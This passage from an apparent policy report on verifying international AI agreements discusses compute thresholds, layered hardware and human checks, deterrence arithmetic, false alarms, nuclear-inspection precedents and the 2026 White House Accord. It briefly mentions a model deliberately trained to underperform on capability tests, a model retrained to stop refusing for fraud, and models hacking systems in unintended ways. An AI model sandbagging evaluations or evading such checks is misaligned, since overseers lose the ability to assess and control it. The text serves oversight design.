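An inspector would find the same chips at both addresses. Timing checks would place both servers in the same location, attestation would confirm that their hardware and firmware are genuine, and a classifier would correctly label both workloads as inference. Neither server is used for training, so no training threshold applies.

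Someone reading the content of the traffic could usually tell them apart, because the fraud ring's messages ask people for their passwords. But a bank may write fake scam messages to train its own staff, so the reader would also have to understand the context. The cloud provider's customer records would help with that.

Evaluating the model would not distinguish these two servers, because both run the same one. A test could show that the model can write a convincing scam, but not that anyone is using it for that. Evaluation would help if the fraud ring had retrained its copy to stop refusing harmful requests. The retrained model would have the same number of weights and could produce the same volume of traffic, but its answers to the test questions would differ. The developer's records are also useful because they can show what data went into a model and which safety tests it failed, neither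 of which affects how much power or bandwidth it uses.

Cankaya considers forbidden uses of an approved model, as in this case, the hardest violations to catch. In Cankaya's example of an agreement, these uses include fraud and covert influence campaigns. Totals such as a model's training compute, or the share of a site's compute used for training, are of little use for checking compliance with such rules. Cankaya therefore wants the traffic records described above to be detailed enough to identify every pass through a model.

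### Choosing a rule that serves its purpose

Baker and colleagues treat choosing a rule and verifying compliance with it as separate problems. A verifier might prove that a model's training used fewer operations than a set limit, or that the model scored below a set mark on a risk test. Someone would still have to show that models within those limits are safe enough. Baker and colleagues leave this mostly to future work, and note that existing tests of both risks and safeguards are limited.

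Some policy aims are easier than others to turn into rules that a verifier can check. Checking a duty to disclose training compute requires only the size of the model and the amount of training data. Checking a ban on deploying models that help people make biological weapons requires a test for that ability, an agreed failing mark, and some assurance that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Where nobody can target the harm precisely, Baker and colleagues accept that cautious thresholds, reviewed regularly, may be necessary.

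They also doubt that any rule can keep a particular ability out of reach forever, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous and algorithms are improving. They would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Under that plan, a threshold can succeed even if smaller models later catch up, provided governments have used the time to prepare.

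### Thresholds as a first filter

Most defenders of thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls compute a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says regulators should not use training compute alone. It notes that models for different kinds of data need vastly different amounts of compute, and that training compute does not reflect how widely people use a model. It concludes that a threshold may work best as a cheap first filter for finding developers who deserve closer attention.

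Even if compute is a poor measure of danger, it can be a useful first filter, which only has to be inexpensive, early and right often enough. The alternatives are less suited to that role. Erben and colleagues point out that officials can run capability tests only once a model exists, that results depend on how the questions are worded, and that a developer could deliberately train a model to do badly. Statistics on how people use a model may measure risk better, but they become available even later and are hard to collect.

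A filter also needs a way to handle the models it misses. The AI Act lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues rely heavily on this power in their reply to Hooker, who argues that smaller models increasingly outperform larger ones. But developers below the threshold don't have to notify anyone on the basis of compute, so the Commission must find these models some other way.

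One check is to compare a model's test scores with its declared training compute. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document the compute used to train it and give the figure to the AI Office on request. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. The developer may have understated the figure, or it may have found a more efficient training method that makes the compute threshold less reliable for everyone else.

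## Combining checks: deterrence, false alarms and protection against abuse

A verifier who doubts each individual check can still learn a lot by combining several. How much they learn depends on whether the checks fail for the same reasons, and on what a cheat expects to lose if one of the checks succeeds.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues think that a fully developed version of any one of their six layers could verify compliance without the others.

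| Layer | Source of evidence | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security | Reports that the chips sign | Most detailed view of how chips are used | Suppliers may be untrustworthy; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings | Some versions fit existing chips | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
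| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Simple and ready to use | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Staff's answers to inspectors | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking, intercepted signals | A state may be able to act alone | Outsiders can hardly check the evidence |

Two checks are independent if a trick that defeats one doesn't help defeat the other. Two checks that each catch half of all violations will together catch 75% if they are independent, but only 50% if the same trick defeats both.

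Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some share weak points. Taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data, so someone who corrupted those computers could defeat both layers. If everyone involved in a violation is loyal and lies well, whistleblower programmes and interviews are both likely to fail. On-chip reports and power sensors work well together because forging a chip's report doesn't change how much power the chip draws.

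Extra checks help most at the weakest subgoal. In the earlier example, a verifier would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% of those at hidden sites. Adding a second, independent check with a 20% success rate would raise detection in declared data centres to 96%, but a careful violator could avoid that check by building a hidden site. Using the same check at hidden sites would raise detection there from 20% to 36%.

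The layers also cover less at small scale. Baker and colleagues think only on-chip features and network taps might verify rules on small deployments of a frontier model. Such a deployment needs so few people that a whistleblower is unlikely, and its power use could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

### When a cheat fears getting caught

Even a fairly low chance of detection may deter a prover that has a lot to lose. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell formalised this idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007). Their *covert adversary* is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They require that honest participants detect cheating with at least a fixed probability, such as 50%, called the deterrence factor. Protocols can be much faster when they do not have to detect cheating with near-certainty.

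Whether a given probability deters someone depends on what is at stake. Cheating doesn't pay if

**chance of getting caught × cost of getting caught > gain from cheating**

Suppose a state would gain $2 billion from a secret training run and lose $10 billion in trade and chip purchases if caught. To deter it, the chance of detection must be above 20%. A single check with a 10% chance of detecting the run gives an expected loss of $1 billion, so the state would still gain by cheating. Three independent checks of that quality have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, which raises the expected loss to $2.7 billion, more than the state would gain.

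Large violations take months, so the verifier has several chances to detect them. A monthly check with only a 5% chance of detecting a violation has a 46% chance of detecting it at least once in a year, as long as the same trick doesn't defeat the check every month.

The condition fails if the gain is very large. A government that expected a lasting military lead worth $50 billion would cheat even if it were certain to be caught, since it would lose only $10 billion. Better detection would deter it only if the detection came early enough to reduce the gain. If inspectors stop a six-month training run after one month, the government gains little from it. A check that works within days is therefore more useful than an equally reliable one that takes a year.

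Deterrence also fails if a state that cheats can deny responsibility. It might blame a technical fault, a rogue employee or a foreign customer who rented the chips. If other governments believe the accusation and act on it in only a third of cases, the 27% chance of detection becomes a 9% chance of punishment, and the expected loss falls to $0.9 billion. Secret intelligence is especially weak here because a government protecting its sources may be unable to show others why it is sure.

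Governments don't have such precise figures, and a leader who underestimates the chance of detection may cheat even when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. The formula is more useful for comparing improvements. In this example, doubling the penalty would deter as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it might be cheaper.

### Innocent mismatches

Aumann and Lindell also require that honest participants not be blamed for cheating. Checks on physical hardware can't guarantee this, because a permitted repair can change a GPU's signed measurements and a new internet provider can slow the GPU's replies.

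Suppose a verifier checks 200 sites every month and two of them are cheating. Each check raises an alarm half the time at a cheating site and 1% of the time at an honest one. In a year the verifier gets 12 real alarms and about 24 false ones, so an alarm is about twice as likely to be false as real.

If a second, independent check with the same error rates followed each alarm, it would confirm about six of the real alarms and only one false alarm every four years. The verifier would have much better grounds for an accusation but would set aside half of the real alarms. If it instead acted on every alarm from six layers, each with a 1% error rate, it would act on a false alarm in nearly 6% of checks on honest sites. A sensible compromise is to ask questions after one alarm and make accusations only when different kinds of evidence agree.

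False accusations also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to behave. What matters is how much cheating *adds* to its chance of punishment:

**(chance of punishment if cheating − chance if honest) × cost > gain**

If the state in the example faces a 27% chance of punishment when it cheats and 10% when it doesn't, cheating adds only $1.7 billion to its expected loss. That is less than the $2 billion gain, so the state again expects to profit from cheating.

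Baker and colleagues note that small violations may be hard to tell from statistical noise when using methods based on random samples and approximation.

The parties therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after a mismatch. If a hash doesn't match or a chip stops answering, the sequence might be:

1. The verifier names the record or serial number, and both sides preserve their logs.
2. The operator explains the mismatch within a few days, for example with repair records.
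3. The verifier repeats the check with a larger sample and a different method.
4. Computers in a sealed facility examine the disputed data and report only whether the explanation fits.
5. Inspectors visit at short notice, open the hardware and interview staff.
6. The verifier refers the case to a political body, which decides on penalties.

An honest operator with a broken chip could usually settle the matter at the second step without revealing anything sensitive. A dishonest operator would have to keep producing evidence that fits its story. Every step needs a deadline, because if an operator can delay for months, the logs may no longer exist.

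An operator might also refuse to continue. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. The verifier would then have to prove only the refusal, which is much harder to deny.

### What nuclear inspectors learned

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, separates checking from punishment by referring apparent violations to states, mainly through reports to the UN Security Council.

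North Korea was an early test of the arrangement. In 1992 the IAEA's samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and in April the agency's board reported it to the Security Council. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. It seems to have wanted the weapon enough to risk the penalties.

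Iran's case shows why the steps between an alarm and an accusation matter. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran. Iran said the traces had arrived on equipment bought abroad, and by 2005 the IAEA's analysis largely supported this explanation for most of them. Suspicion was reasonable because Iran had hidden other nuclear work, but the traces alone would have been poor evidence that Iran had made the highly enriched uranium itself.

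Nuclear inspectors also face measurement error. A plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kilograms without the loss showing clearly in its accounts. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras as well as the accounts, much as a verifier of AI hardware would combine several checks.

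Harack, Trager and colleagues cite another precedent in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. They argue that new ways of verifying missiles towards the end of the Cold War helped make the treaty possible. It banned a whole class of missiles, so a single one found after the deadline for destroying them was a violation. Most proposed AI rules would allow the hardware but forbid some of its uses, which requires far more intrusive checks.

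Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect. They are separate objects with serial numbers, and many can identify themselves with a signed message, whereas plutonium in a processing plant is a liquid or powder that inspectors have to measure.

In most other respects, chips are harder to monitor than nuclear material. Plutonium and uranium are radioactive and leave traces that inspectors can collect on a cloth, but a computation leaves no such residue. Turning reactor fuel into a bomb takes special plants and usually months of work, while an operator can switch a cluster from permitted to forbidden work in minutes. Seizing stolen plutonium removes the danger, but seizing chips does nothing about a model whose weights someone has already copied. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given AI model, while the amount of plutonium needed for a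 bomb changes little.

### Costs for those who are watched

Harack and colleagues call the central political difficulty the *transparency-security tradeoff*, meaning that what a state reveals to show its compliance may make it less secure. Companies have the same difficulty with trade secrets. A sealed facility that releases only a verdict would protect most of these secrets, but even a yes-or-no answer can be valuable to a rival if it reveals whether a model can do something. The facility would also bring together secrets that were previously spread out, making it an attractive target.

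Hash commitments and random samples help protect users' privacy by keeping most of their conversations from the verifier. The threshold of thousands of chips also exempts small companies and home computers, but it gives less protection to people who rent hardware than to people who own it. A question to a chatbot about an illness uses very little compute, but it passes through a data centre large enough to be monitored. A court could also demand the conversations that the operator has to archive for the verifier.

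Attackers can try to exploit any device that inspectors add to a data centre, and the same concern drives the dispute over backdoors in Nvidia's chips. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet taps and sensors extensively and tightly constrain what these devices can do. A device that only receives a copy of the light in a fibre is safer than one that data must pass through, because a fault in it can't interrupt service. Vetting also delays fixes, because if engineers later found a flaw, both sides would have to examine the new software before it could be installed. In the meantime, they would have to choose between running a device with a known flaw and suspending the check.

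The fourth drawback is that monitoring gives power to whoever runs it. A complete list of a country's AI data centres would help saboteurs as well as inspectors. A government could use records collected for a safety agreement to watch political opponents or favour companies it likes. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detection might improve interviews but would be open to abuse.

For devices that can enforce rules as well as check them, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, but it is hard to choose how many. If three states must all agree, any one of them can protect an ally that cheats, but if two are enough, two allies can shut down the third state's chips.

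Monitoring can also benefit those who accept it. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how exported chips are used, it could replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules. Chipmakers could then sell more chips, and customers with harmless purposes could buy what they need. A company might reasonably accept some inspection in return for access to a market.

### How soon it could work

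The layers that depend on people are closest to being ready, because governments already know how to run whistleblower programmes and interviews. The on-chip and off-chip layers still need a lot of research, and Baker and colleagues want pilot programmes and teams of attackers to test the equipment before governments rely on it.

Harack and colleagues estimated what states could verify at once and what they could verify after five years of serious effort:

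| Agreement | If implemented at once | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

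The most important change is in the fourth row. Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI development and use in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One scheme would need simple, narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that all sides have checked and that can analyse confidential data without revealing it. Cankaya's design, which has a gateway and a sealed facility, is similar.

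This conclusion is more robust than it may look, because Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, and a scheme that works under those should also work under easier conditions. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which treaties may also have to cover.

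The assumptions make the design more cautious, but not the schedule. The work would take a few years after governments commit to a serious effort, and so far it consists mostly of designs and small pilots. Starting late would also make the task larger. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years. Equipment designed for the largest data centres would then miss most of the sites capable of that work.

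It will probably take longer before these checks can cover weapons. A drone that runs its own AI model moves around and may be secret, and few armies would let a rival examine its software in detail.

### The White House Accord

Governments have so far agreed on much less demanding checks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four kinds of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

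- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs

None of the Accord's four commitments requires counting chips, checking their location or tapping a data centre's cables. Nvidia also signed, but the commitments cover models, not the hardware it sells. The closest the Accord comes to network monitoring is a promise that companies will ensure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. A company would find it hard to keep that promise without recording what its agents connect to, but the Accord, as Mascellino describes it, lets each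 company choose its method.

The Accord is voluntary. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In the deterrence condition, the penalty for getting caught is mostly embarrassment, unless the same conduct also breaks a law. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

At first the Accord had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal safety teams, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline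 for hiring one just by signing a contract.

It is also unclear who counts as an independent auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells this kind of assessment and would gain from stricter requirements, but her objection is a good one. For example, an auditor might agree to a narrow scope, or help design the controls under review, and then issue a favourable report. The "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro indictment is an alleged example of the people under inspection influencing the choice of inspector. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, explain their methods, say what they left out and accept an independent review of their work.

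### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI with other governments. The G20 is a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the proposal's four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

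The third guardrail could one day include hardware and network checks, but the announcement mentions neither. It also doesn't specify whether the experts could enter data centres, read logs or choose their own questions. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which may clarify some of this.

If the Compact relies on voluntary evaluations, it will add little to what the institute already offers companies. It would add more if the standards required developers to keep independent logs of their agents' connections and to declare their large clusters. Developers could start doing both with existing technology, and inspectors would then have records to check once better equipment is ready.
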